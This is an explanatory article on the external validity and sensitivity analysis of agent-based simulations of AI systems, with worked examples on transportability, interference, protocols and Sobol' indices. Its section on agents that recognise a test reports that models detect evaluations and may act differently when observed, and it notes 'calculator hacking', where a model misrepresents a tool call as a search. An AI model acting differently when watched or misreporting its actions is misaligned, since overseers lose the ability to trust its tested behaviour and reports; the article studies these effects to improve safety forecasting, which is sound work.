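# External validity and sensitivity analysis in agent-based simulations of AI systems

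## What agent-based simulations of AI systems are and what external validity means

An agent-based simulation is a computer model in which many separate agents act and interact by set rules, and the researcher observes the result for the whole population. Social scientists, ecologists and epidemiologists use the method widely. Gallagher and Bryson (2017), in *Agent-based Modelling*, describe it as a way to understand the collective effects of what individuals do. The usual textbook example, also used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Squares of two colours sit on a chessboard, and each has a preference about the colour of its neighbours. Schelling found that the board became fully segregated under both strong and mild preferences. The segregation results from the interaction between squares,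 as no individual square's rule specifies it.

Researchers now build agent-based models in which AI agents trade, share a resource or live under an institution's rules. Some then use the findings to argue for rules on real AI systems. Those arguments depend on the simulation's external validity, which is the extent to which a result found in the simulation also holds in the target system. The target system is the real deployment, or class of deployments, that the researchers want to learn about.

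### A small example

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is about the smallest simulation that has all the parts of an agent-based simulation. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran it with two players over ten rounds in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. In each round, both players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore scores more in any single round, whatever the other player does, but two players who always defect finish with 10 points each, while two who always cooperate finish with 30.

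The players are the agents. The interaction protocol is the set of rules for who meets whom, in what order, what they see and what they remember. Here, the same two players meet every time, move simultaneously and have a record of earlier rounds. The main outcome measured is the cooperation rate, the share of choices that were "cooperate". A run is one execution of the whole game, and a seed is the number that fixes its random draws. Ye and colleagues did 30 runs with different seeds for every version of the game, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. A factor is anything the researchers vary on purpose, such as the instructions to the players. An artificial market can have the same structure, with a thousand players instead of two and money instead of points.

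### Three ways to build an agent

A scripted agent follows fixed, hand-written rules. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rule might be to cooperate first and then copy the other player's last move. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) gives an economic example, in which an agent buys some of a resource if the price is at a certain level and the agent's need has reached a threshold. Anyone can read such a rule and see what it assumes. The drawback is that the modeller has decided in advance how the agents behave.

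An agent that learns by reinforcement starts without a strategy. It tries actions, receives a reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that have earned more. In the game above, it could estimate how many points each choice tends to earn after each possible previous round, and update that estimate every time it plays. The researcher writes the reward and the learning rule but not the behaviour, which can take a great many rounds to emerge.

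A language-model agent uses a large language model to make its decisions. The program describes the game and its history in words, and the model replies with text that contains its choice. Because nobody wrote the decision rule, it can't be read in the code, and it may depend on things that no modeller would consider part of the game. Ye and colleagues gave agents the same persona, a strategic player trying to maximise its payoff, written as prose, a bulleted list or a table. Changing the layout moved the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points in gpt-5.2 and by 1 point in another model.

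Many simulations mix these designs. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats the division of behaviour between language models and rules as a central design question.

### Simulated people and simulated AI agents

*Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of how opinions spread through populations, describes two ways researchers use language-model agents. In one, the agents stand in for people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this lets researchers test hypotheses about human behaviour where real experiments are difficult or costly. In the other use, the agents stand for deployed AI agents, such as purchasing assistants, and the researcher wants to know what a population of those would do. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such populations deserve study in their own right.

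Simulations of people and simulations of AI systems are easy to confuse because they can use identical software. The same ten-round game with the same model could serve as evidence about human cooperation or about two companies' purchasing agents. Much of the methodological criticism concerns only simulations of people. Ye and colleagues, for instance, restrict their argument to human-like agents. Researchers therefore need to check whether each criticism also holds for simulations of AI systems before applying it to them.

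*Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2025) describes two defects in language models as stand-ins for people. They drift towards an "average persona", giving much more uniform answers in economic games than people do. Safety training also makes them less likely to act out conflict or aggression, so a simulated society may look calmer than a real one. But if the target system is a market of purchasing agents that all run on one language model, the real agents may show the same uniformity and avoidance of conflict. The simulation can use the same language model as the deployed agents, and then there is no need to show that the simulated model resembles the real one.

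The artificial part is then the world around the model. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) simulated a market in which a buyer agent and a seller agent negotiate a hotel booking. In 43 of the 60 buyer profiles they invented, the alternative to booking had negative value, which makes a buyer easier to please. Zhu and Chang warn that real customers may not be like this. Their agents also ran on small, compressed open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so even the model is realistic only if a company would deploy it.

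Other complaints carry over in a changed form. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports the objection that nobody can tell whether the best-known results on emergent behaviour show a genuine social process or a model repeating experiments from its training text. This is close to fatal for a study of people, but the worry is narrower for a study of AI agents. An agent that recognises the Prisoner's Dilemma may give the textbook answer, but act differently in a supplier negotiation that has the same payoffs and appears in no textbook.

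### Why simulate at all

Some of these populations do not exist yet. Lee and colleagues hold that no current system meets their demanding definition of a full society of AI agents, which requires a large population of autonomous agents that have their own objectives and interact over a sustained period under shared rules. Agent-only social networks do already exist. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) mentions one, Moltbook, with tens of thousands of agents. But nobody can yet observe an economy in which agents do most of the buying and selling.

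Other failures are too harmful to try out in the real world, and some of them appear only when agents interact. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that "a system of safe agents is not necessarily a safe system of agents". For example, selling agents might collude under some platform rule. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal this, but a simulation could do so before any customers are harmed.

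The main way to validate a simulation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to compare its output with observations. This is hard because people tend to use simulations where observations are scarce. The encyclopedia also reports a proposal by the philosopher Giuseppe Primiero that some agent-based simulations should be judged against an intended system instead of an existing one. This helps designers more than regulators, since deployed systems often differ from what their designers intended.

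### Checking the simulation from the inside

Several things can go wrong before the target system even comes into it.

*Verification* asks whether the code does what its authors intended. Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009), in *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*, define an error as a mismatch between what the developer thinks the model is and what it actually is. A programmer might mean to loop through every agent and write code that reaches only some of them. Subtler cases come from arithmetic. On an ordinary computer 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 comes out slightly below zero, so an agent whose rule is to keep trading until its balance turns negative would stop when the balance ought to be exactly nil. Passing verification does not make a model valid: the code may faithfully carry out a bad idea. (Some authors call verification "internal validation", which invites confusion with the next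 term.)

*Internal validity* is the extent to which a difference between two versions of a simulation comes from what the researcher meant to change. Zhu and Chang report a failure of internal validity in their own simulation, which was meant to test two platform rules, or guardrails. One blocked talk about the buyer's budget, urgency and alternatives, and the other stopped sellers from forcing extras such as breakfast or a view into the basic offer. In the first version of the simulation, the guardrails together raised welfare, meaning the buyer's gain plus the seller's profit, by 87.4 units with a small model, 35.0 with a medium one and 28.8 with a larger one.

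But the two groups of sellers filled in different forms. A seller without guardrails had to offer one bundle, which the buyer could take or leave. A seller with guardrails offered a base and optional add-ons, and the buyer's program picked the best combination. When Zhu and Chang used the same form and the same way of choosing for both groups, the original evidence of a benefit disappeared. The effects became +7.2, −13.9 and +23.8, and only the negative one was statistically distinguishable from zero. They do not conclude that guardrails do harm, because they ran only one dialogue per buyer in each condition.

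*Construct validity* is the extent to which a measure, or a role, captures what it is named for. The hotel sellers had instructions to be "self-interested". If that label fits, sellers under stronger pressure to make a profit should earn more. They earned less, averaging 33.8 units against 57.5 under the standard instructions, although they asked more probing questions. This check covered only three buyer profiles with two dialogues each, which is far too few to show that the sellers were indifferent to money. But nobody has yet shown that they were pursuing it, which a finding about "self-interested sellers" requires. Measures can be mislabeled too. A lower price on a booking that would have happened anyway moves money from seller to buyer, so a study that reports the buyer's gain as "welfare" is mislabeling a transfer.

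### Robust and still false

Even if a simulation passes all of this, its external validity still has to be established. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this takes "an argument of some substance", for laboratory experiments as much as for simulations. How substantial the argument must be depends on the claim. An exact figure for next year's prices needs more support than a statement that prices will tend to rise, which is why *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* reports only patterns, not point estimates.

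Claims about the effects of new rules are among the hardest to validate, because a simulation can reproduce a familiar pattern through the wrong mechanism. Zhao and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver: two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers correctly, but most people do not multiply that way. A simulation with the wrong mechanism may still forecast well enough while conditions stay the same, but a new rule changes those conditions and may make its forecasts unreliable.

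*Robustness* is a separate property, the extent to which a result holds under reasonable changes to the simulation. It is usually measured by sensitivity analysis, the study of how much the output changes with each input. Robustness tests are good at catching what Galán and colleagues call artefacts, which are results that come from an assumption the modeller took to be harmless. Their example is a pattern that appears when the agents are on a grid of squares and disappears when they are on a grid of hexagons. Ye and colleagues want such tests done before anyone draws scientific conclusions from simulated societies, and a swing of 76 points from a change of layout supports their view.

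However, a robust result can be false of the target system, and the hotel market shows how. Zhu and Chang also ran this market with scripted sellers. Suppose a bundle is worth V to the buyer and costs the seller C, and the buyer's best alternative is worth o. The buyer accepts any price p for which V − p is at least o, so the most the seller can charge is V − o, which leaves a profit of V − o − C. Welfare is the buyer's gain, V − p − o, plus the seller's profit, p − C, which also comes to V − o − C because the price cancels. So a seller who knows the buyer's values and faces no other cap on price will maximise profit by choosing the bundle with the highest welfare, and will keep all of that welfare as profit.

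It follows that no guardrail can raise welfare in this market. One could invent new buyers, change the costs and rerun with a million seeds, and the effect would never turn positive. As findings go, that is extremely robust. Zhu and Chang then tried a second scripted seller, which forces extras into the offer that cost more than they are worth to the buyer. These are the average effects of applying both guardrails, over the same 60 buyers:

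| Scripted seller | Buyer's gain | Seller's profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit | +44.0 | −68.5 | −24.5 |
| Forces wasteful extras | +44.0 | −25.3 | +18.7 |

If real selling agents resemble the second seller, the robust finding from the first has the wrong sign. A robustness test that also varied the seller would have shown that the finding depends on which seller is used. But a test covers only the alternatives its designers include, and real selling agents may resemble neither script. Only evidence about those agents can show whether the finding applies to them.

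*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares language-model agents with the participants in a human experiment and finds that the agents match the participants as a group but not as individuals. This result changed little across personas and repeated runs, so anyone who used those agents to explain how individual people decide would consistently get a wrong answer. Stable results can also hide faulty code. Galán and colleagues quote a remark by the modellers Robert Axtell and Joshua Epstein that population-level patterns often survive disturbances in how single agents perform, which makes bugs harder to spot.

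A fragile result can also be true of the target system. When the agents stand for people, the layout of a persona corresponds to nothing in the real world, so a result that depends on it is an artefact. A deployed AI agent, however, does have a prompt with a particular layout. If a company runs gpt-5.2 with its instructions in a table, the simulation runs that use the table are the relevant ones for that company's agents, as long as the prompt stays the same.

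## What must match for a simulated result to hold in deployment

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) ask which assumptions, if true, would justify applying a result from one population to another. Researchers tend to list threats to generalisation instead, and Pearl and Bareinboim suspect this is because citing a threat looks prudent, whereas stating an assumption invites criticism. For a simulation of AI systems, the assumptions concern the agents, the population mix, the interaction protocol, the incentives, the tools and environment, the length and scale of the run, and the outcome measure. These can differ between simulation and deployment, provided the differences don't change the result.

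### Agents and population mix

The agents are the easiest part to match, because the simulation can use the same model, prompt, memory and tools as the deployment. If the model or prompt differs, each simulated agent may cause harm more or less often than its real counterpart.

The right agents can still be present in the wrong proportions. Pearl and Bareinboim treat this as a problem of *transportability*, and their example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment in every age group. New Yorkers are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can take the Los Angeles result for each age group, weight it by that group's share of New York's population, and add up:

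P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here y is the outcome, z is the age group, and the star marks the target population. do(x) means somebody imposed x, as in an experiment, rather than just observing it. For AI agents, z becomes the agent type, x could be a marketplace rule, and the rate in the target is each type's rate times its share of the target, summed over all types.

Suppose researchers simulate a market with careful, careless and hostile agents, and include many hostile ones in order to study them, but the real market has very few.

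| Agent type | Harm rate | Share in simulation | Adds | Share in deployment | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2% | 50% | 1.0 | 90% | 1.8 |
| Careless | 10% | 30% | 3.0 | 9% | 0.9 |
| Hostile | 40% | 20% | 8.0 | 1% | 0.4 |
| All | | | 12.0% | | 3.1% |

The overall rate falls by about three quarters, although no agent behaves differently. Hostile agents cause two thirds of the harm in the simulation but only about an eighth of it in deployment, so a rule that stopped every hostile agent would prevent far less of the harm in the real market than in the simulation.

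This assumes that each type has the same harm rate in simulation and deployment. Pearl and Bareinboim show how that assumption can fail when the types are only a proxy for the factor that determines the outcome. Suppose a trial in Los Angeles recorded language skill instead of age, but people's responses depend on age. New Yorkers with a given skill level may be much older than Angelenos with the same level, in which case the results for each skill level do not carry over. Sorting AI agents by vendor could fail in the same way if the harm depends on the instructions that operators write. An agent type that exists only in deployment is a worse problem, because there is no simulated harm rate to put into the sum.

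A rule can also change the mix of agents. Suppose the marketplace starts requiring a deposit from every operator, and half of the careful agents leave because their operators find it too much trouble. Of every hundred original agents, 45 careful, 9 careless and 1 hostile remain. The harm rate rises from 3.1% to 4.0%, again with no change in anyone's behaviour. The correct weights are therefore each type's share after the rule takes effect. Pearl and Bareinboim make the same correction for a biological marker that the treatment itself alters. They can sometimes estimate the new weights from observations in the target population, but no such observations exist for a rule that nobody has tried.

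*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a complete procedure for deciding whether a valid formula exists for carrying an experimental result from one population to another, and for computing that formula. The user has to supply a diagram of what causes what, marked with the places where the two populations may differ. Data alone cannot determine the diagram, because two different causal diagrams can fit the same data and require different formulas.

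### Interference

Interference occurs when one agent's behaviour or outcome depends on what other agents do. Markets, commons and institutions involve a lot of interference, which is much of the reason for simulating them. It also makes the reweighting formula invalid, because the rate for each agent type then changes with the mix of types.

Suppose the careful agents cause harm only after a hostile agent has misled them, they deal with hostile agents in proportion to hostile agents' share of the market, and one in ten of those dealings ends in harm. With 20% hostile agents, the careful agents' harm rate is 20% × 10% = 2%, the simulated rate. With 1% hostile agents, it is 0.1%. The careful agents then add 0.09 percentage points to the overall harm rate instead of 1.8, so the deployed rate is about 1.4%, less than half of what the formula gave.

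The error can also go the other way. Twenty hostile agents in a hundred may compete for the same victims, while a single hostile agent has no competition. If its harm rate therefore rose from 40% to 90%, and the careful agents stayed at 2%, the overall harm rate would be 3.6%.

If r(z, m) is the harm rate of type z in a population with mix m, the quantity of interest is

harm in the target = Σ_z r(z, m\*) × m\*(z)

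where m\* is the deployed mix. A simulation at 50/30/20 yields the rates for that mix only, and no reweighting will turn them into the rates at 90/9/1. Researchers have to run the simulation at the deployed mix, or at enough different mixes to see how the rates move.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* lists two problems that give reason to expect interference among language-model agents in particular. In *conformity bias*, agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them independently. In *monoculture collapse*, agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. An average harm rate would conceal monoculture collapse, because a rate of 3.1% might mean that about three agents in a hundred fail on any given day, or that all of them fail together on eleven days of the year.

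### Interaction protocol and initial information

The order in which agents act can be enough to determine the result. For example, two scripted agents might play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which each copies the other's most recent visible move. If there is no move to copy yet, agent A defects and agent B cooperates.

- When both move simultaneously, they swap moves every round, and the cooperation rate is 50%.
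- When A moves first in each round and B sees the move before replying, both defect throughout, and the rate is 0%.
- When B moves first, both cooperate throughout, and the rate is 100%.

Many simulation programs run the agents in a fixed loop, one after another, whereas real participants act at different times and may receive several messages between decisions. Li and Tao (2026), in *Position*, argue that choices like this can dominate the results of language-model simulations, although researchers often treat them as implementation details.

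Their proposal is to write every simulation down as a partially observable Markov game. In a Markov game, agents act repeatedly in a world whose next state depends on its current state and on everybody's actions. "Partially observable" means that each agent sees only part of that state. Li and Tao's version states explicitly who sees what and who acts when. Each step goes as follows:

1. A visibility mechanism determines what each agent sees.
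2. A scheduler picks the agents that may act.
3. Each of those agents chooses an action, given what it sees, its memory and beliefs, and the set-up of its language model.
4. The agents' memories and beliefs update.
5. A transition rule changes the environment and the network of connections in response to all the actions.

A reward function specifies how incentives, costs and enforcement turn actions into consequences. An initial distribution specifies which agents exist at the start, who is connected to whom, and what each agent knows.

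This lets researchers compare a simulation with a deployment item by item. On a real marketplace, for example, the search ranking is part of the visibility mechanism. A simulation that shows every offer to every buyer uses a different mechanism, so it might overstate competition between sellers.

What agents know at the start of a simulation should match what they would know in deployment, and this gets less attention than it should. Li and Tao complain that simulations assume agents are aware of information just because it exists. Simulations of a new regulation usually describe it in every agent's prompt, so all the agents know about it from the first step. In deployment, an agent may know about the regulation only if its operator has updated the prompt or the agent happens to look it up. If the regulation halves the harm from agents that know about it, and 30% of otherwise similar agents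 do, harm falls by 15%, not 50%. Even the 15% figure is unreliable if there is interference, meaning that some agents' knowledge of the regulation affects how much harm other agents cause.

In their position paper, Li and Tao argue from the design of existing simulators and do not measure how often the protocol dominates. They consider only agents that stand in for people, but the order of moves matters just as much when the agents stand for deployed AI systems, as the two scripted agents show.

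### Incentives, tools and environment

A real fine takes money from an agent's operator, who may then rewrite the agent's instructions or switch it off. A simulated fine may be only a sentence in the prompt, and if the simulation has no operators, it leaves out what may be the main way the fine works. Li and Tao warn that when agents only exchange messages, rules that act through incentives or constraints are either left out of the simulation or added as improvised prompt instructions. Researchers may then miss a real effect or find one that does not exist. Agents also may not respond as expected to a stated incentive, as with the hotel sellers who earned less under stronger pressure to make a profit.

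In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI directly measured the effect of a mismatch in tools and environment. They took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, had a newer model write the next reply, and used automatic graders to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used these counts as forecasts. Once the newer model was in use, they ran the same graders on its real conversations and compared the results with the forecasts.

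Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own production conversations. This guaranteed that the mix of conversations was right, so any remaining gap had to come from the environment. Most of the largest errors came from the environment, and with a perfect one the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect that the main cause was a difference between their sampling software and the production software, which few readers of a simulation study would think to ask about. They say they have since fixed it.

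Agents that edit files or send requests are harder to simulate because developers don't want an unreleased model acting on live systems. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, another language model simulated the tools' responses. A GPT-5.4 judge then compared a real continuation with a simulated one. At first, it mistook the simulated one for the real one in 11.6% of cases. This rose to 49.5% when the simulating model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only network access. A judge that could not tell them apart would be wrong 50% of the time.

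### Length and scale

If 50 agents are drawn at random from a market in which 1% are hostile, about three runs out of five will contain no hostile agent. With 500 agents, fewer than one run in a hundred will contain none. Li and Tao give further reasons why shrinking a population in proportion can distort the results. Small groups can set off cascades, and a few well-connected agents can decide the outcome. Small populations also vary more from run to run, which can produce apparent effects that disappear at a larger scale.

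The length of a run can also change behaviour. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that knows which round is the last has nothing to gain from cooperating in it, whereas two companies whose purchasing agents trade every week have no announced last round. A short run also leaves out slow changes. In *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) object to simulations with fixed tasks in closed environments, because real agents change their surroundings and then adapt to those changes. They want simulations that evolve without a fixed end, and they welcome unpredictability. Such simulations may be good for discovering what could happen, but they are less useful to a regulator who needs a forecast, because as they evolve they will probably look less and less like any particular deployment.

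### Outcome measure

The weights used to calculate a harm rate have to be shares of the unit in its denominator, such as transactions. The 3.1% in the example is a rate per transaction, calculated on the assumption that hostile agents make up 1% of the population and carry out 1% of the transactions. If each of them trades twenty times as often as any other agent, they carry out about 17% of the transactions, and the harm rate is 9.0%.

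The simulated outcome may also have no counterpart in the deployment's records. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that companies log clicks, delays, retention and completed tasks. A company can use these records to check whether the system meets the company's goals, but not whether users can verify what the system tells them or who has to clean up after its mistakes. If a simulation finds that a rule improves buyers' welfare but the marketplace records only completed bookings, researchers cannot confirm or refute the finding there until someone also measures buyers' welfare.

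### Agents that recognise a test

Even if everything above matches, the deployed model may behave differently in the simulation because it can tell that it is in one. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that an interaction is part of a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separately measures whether a model recognises a test, whether it says so, and whether it acts on that recognition. The results differ greatly across the three.

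Models can often tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real traffic. It labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, measured how the internal activations of six open models differ between prompts like "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", then used that difference to sort real chats from benchmark questions. Given one of each, the method ranked the two correctly more than 70% of the time at the best layer of every model, compared with 50% for guessing.

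Models' reasoning traces seldom mention being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that 11 of 15 models treated the interaction as a test in under 5% of their reasoning traces in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also finds extremely low rates, but warns that models are probably sometimes aware of being tested without revealing it. For GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues found explicit reasoning about being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts from alignment tests, which look for scheming or cheating, depending on the test, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

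These rates also depend on how replies are scored, so "models rarely mention it" is a weaker finding than it looks. Heidari and colleagues had a GPT-5.4 judge score replies from 0 to 3, with instructions to pick the lower score when unsure, and at least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0. When they had replies scored from 0 to 100 instead, between 57% and 67% of replies from the finished versions of two models scored above 0, mostly near the top of the scale.

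Researchers disagree about whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. In their review of the evidence, Heidari and colleagues cite Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), who inserted statements of awareness into the reasoning of open models and found limited effects on benchmark behaviour. But they also cite Aranguri and Bloom (2026), who found that stated awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety test, and Schoen and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the tests. The effect probably varies between models and tests, so a researcher can't assume it is zero.

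Most of this evidence comes from tests of a single model, not from populations. But a simulated market with invented goods and a tidy list of rules would look at least as artificial as most tests. If awareness of being tested makes agents behave better, the simulation understates harm. In the example above, if the careful agents' true rate were 4% and the simulation recorded 2%, deployed harm would be 4.9% rather than 3.1%. Agents might also behave worse if they think the market is a game in which nobody can get hurt. Comparing two rules is safer than relying on a single rate, as long as awareness shifts the results under both rules equally. It may not, because a rule that tells agents about monitoring could itself make the simulation look more like a test.

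A test can still represent deployment when the model suspects it is being tested, depending on what causes the suspicion. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. If a real task looks like a test, the model will be suspicious in deployment too, so the test still represents deployment reasonably well. Suspicion caused by a fake-looking environment would not carry over to deployment, so it makes the test less representative. To separate the two, the institute collected real tasks from its own staff's use of a coding agent, Claude Code.

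### Tests built from deployment traffic

Building a test from real conversations removes most of the clues that it is a test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rewrite replies in real ChatGPT conversations, all three of their measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 84% of cases where a misbehaviour's real frequency changed by at least half between models. In cases where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for the prompts. But for GPT-5.4 it did not beat the simple forecast that every rate would stay the same, largely because many rates hardly moved. It also can't find very rare failures, so one that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of a million.

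Outsiders do not have OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The typical error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. The WildChat error is small enough for a rough independent check on a chatbot, but Williams and colleagues note that nobody has validated a similar public substitute for agents that use tools.

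Interference also limits the method when it is applied to populations of agents. Each test keeps the conversation so far and replaces only the next reply. In a market, for example, a test could take a log of real negotiations and have a new model make the next offer. The other agents' earlier moves would be realistic, because they happened, but they would be responses to the old model. The test would show how one newcomer behaves in the existing market, but not how prices settle after every seller has switched to the new model and they have all begun to react to each other.

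## How sensitivity analysis works

No simulation matches its target system in every respect, so researchers need to know which mismatches matter. Sensitivity analysis helps by measuring how much the output changes when each factor changes. For example, suppose researchers have guessed the share of adversarial agents in a simulation. A wrong guess matters little if the harm rate barely changes with that share, but if the rate changes a lot, they need to measure the share in the real system.

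An invented market shows what the main methods do. It has two factors, the adversarial share A and the agents' reasoning depth D. Each is either low (0) or high (1), with equal chance, and the harm in a run is

harm = 10 + 20A + 60AD

There are always 10 units of harm. A high adversarial share adds 20, and deep reasoning adds another 60, but only if the adversarial share is high too. The researchers don't know this formula. They can only choose A and D, run the simulation and look at the harm:

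| | D low | D high |
|---|---|---|
| A low | 10 | 10 |
| A high | 30 | 90 |

The mean is 35, and the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 1,075.

### Changing one factor at a time

The obvious method, changing one factor at a time and resetting it before changing the next, can miss interactions between factors. Suppose the baseline has a low adversarial share (A) and low reasoning depth (D), and the harm is 10. Raising A increases the harm to 30, while raising D leaves it at 10, so the researchers conclude that reasoning depth is irrelevant. But when A is high, raising D triples the harm from 30 to 90. If the baseline had high A and low D, raising D would increase the harm by 60 and lowering A would reduce it by 20, so the researchers would conclude that D matters three times as much as A.

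This gets worse with more factors. With six, even if researchers push each one to both ends of its range, the points they test enclose only 1/720 of the space of possible settings. One-at-a-time analysis is still popular. Among 18 papers in economics and finance, the systematic review *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) counted eight one-at-a-time analyses and five global ones, which vary all the factors together over their whole ranges. Global analyses were more common in computer science, with 21 against nine one-at-a-time. In *sensobol*, Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) attribute the method's popularity partly to a lack of skills and resources, and partly to the "destructive honesty" of global methods, which can reveal so much uncertainty that a model is no use for policy.

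Changing one factor at a time is still a sensible way to begin, because if the program crashes, the researcher knows which change caused it. But it is a mistake to conclude from this method that a factor is irrelevant. *Which Sensitivity Analysis Method Should I Use for My Agent-Based Model?* (ten Broeke, van Voorn and Ligtenberg, 2016) compared several methods on a model of agents harvesting a renewable resource. It found that no method gave a complete picture, and it recommends starting with an extended one-at-a-time analysis because this is good at uncovering the mechanisms in a model.

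### Morris screening

The statistician Max Morris kept the single steps but took them from many random starting points. Each step gives an *elementary effect*, the change in output per unit of change in the factor:

d_i(x) = [y(x_1, …, x_i + Δ, …, x_k) − y(x)] / Δ

Here y is the output, x is the current setting of all k factors, and Δ is the size of the step. The researcher calculates many of these effects for each factor, then takes their mean and standard deviation. In the example, A has elementary effects of 20 and 80, depending on D, so the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 30. D has effects of 0 and 60, with a mean of 30 and the same standard deviation, so the researcher can now see that D is important.

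Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, explain how to read the results of Morris's method. If a factor's effects are all zero, the factor doesn't affect the output. If they are all the same non-zero number, the factor changes the output by a fixed amount per unit, whatever the values of the other factors. If they vary, the factor interacts with others or its effect is nonlinear, and the method doesn't distinguish between the two. Effects with opposite signs can cancel out when averaged, so many researchers average the absolute values instead.

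The method needs few runs because one random path through the settings, changing each factor once without changing it back, takes k + 1 runs and gives one effect for every factor. Francom and Nachtsheim tried it on a model of the strength of metals with ten inputs. With 44 runs, they identified the same top three inputs as in their variance-based analysis, which took much more computation. A few paths can still miss something by chance. In the market example, there is a one in sixteen chance that four random paths would all change D while A is low.

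### Sobol' indices

Variance-based analysis divides the variance of the output among the factors and their combinations. The usual measures are the indices of the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. A factor's *first-order index* is

S_i = V[E(Y | X_i)] / V(Y)

where Y is the output, X_i is the factor, E is an average and V is a variance. For A, the average harm is 10 when A is low and 60 when it is high. The variance of those two averages is 625, and 625 / 1,075 = 0.58. For D, the averages are 20 and 50, their variance is 225, and the index is 0.21. In words, the first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if somebody found out the true value of that one factor.

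The *total-order index* also includes every interaction that the factor takes part in:

T_i = E[V(Y | X_~i)] / V(Y)

X_~i means all the factors except i. The total-order index for factor i is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if all the other factors were known. Calculating it for D means holding A fixed and measuring how much the harm varies with D. When A is low, the harm doesn't vary, so the variance is 0. When A is high, the harm is 30 or 90, which has a variance of 900. The average of the two variances is 450, and dividing that by the total variance of 1,075 gives an index of 0.42. The same steps for A give variances of 100 and 1,600, an average of 850 and an index of 0.79.

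The two first-order indices add up to 0.79. The remaining 0.21 comes from the interaction between A and D, so each factor's total-order index is 0.21 higher than its first-order index. The total-order indices add up to 1.21 because both include the interaction.

According to Puy and colleagues, researchers can use the first-order index to decide which factor to measure better first, and the total-order index to decide which factors to hold constant. A factor with a total-order index of zero can be held constant because it contributes nothing to the variance. A first-order index of zero isn't enough to justify this, because the factor may still act through interactions.

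*From Model-Based Screening to Data-Driven Surrogates* (Saves, Mastio and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gap between first-order and total-order indices in a simulation of foxes, bandicoots and grass with 13 factors. The energy a bandicoot gets from a meal had a first-order index of 7.6% and a total-order index of 45.9%, the highest total-order index of any factor. A linear analysis of the same simulation attributed only 0.09% of the variance to this factor, so anyone using that analysis to choose which factors to drop would have dropped the most influential one.

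To estimate the indices, researchers draw two random lists of N settings each. For each factor, they copy the first list and replace that factor's values with those from the second. Each setting in the first list differs from its counterpart in the copy only in that factor, so half the average squared difference between their outputs estimates the numerator of T_i. Each setting in the second list shares only that factor with its counterpart in the copy, and researchers use these pairs to estimate S_i.

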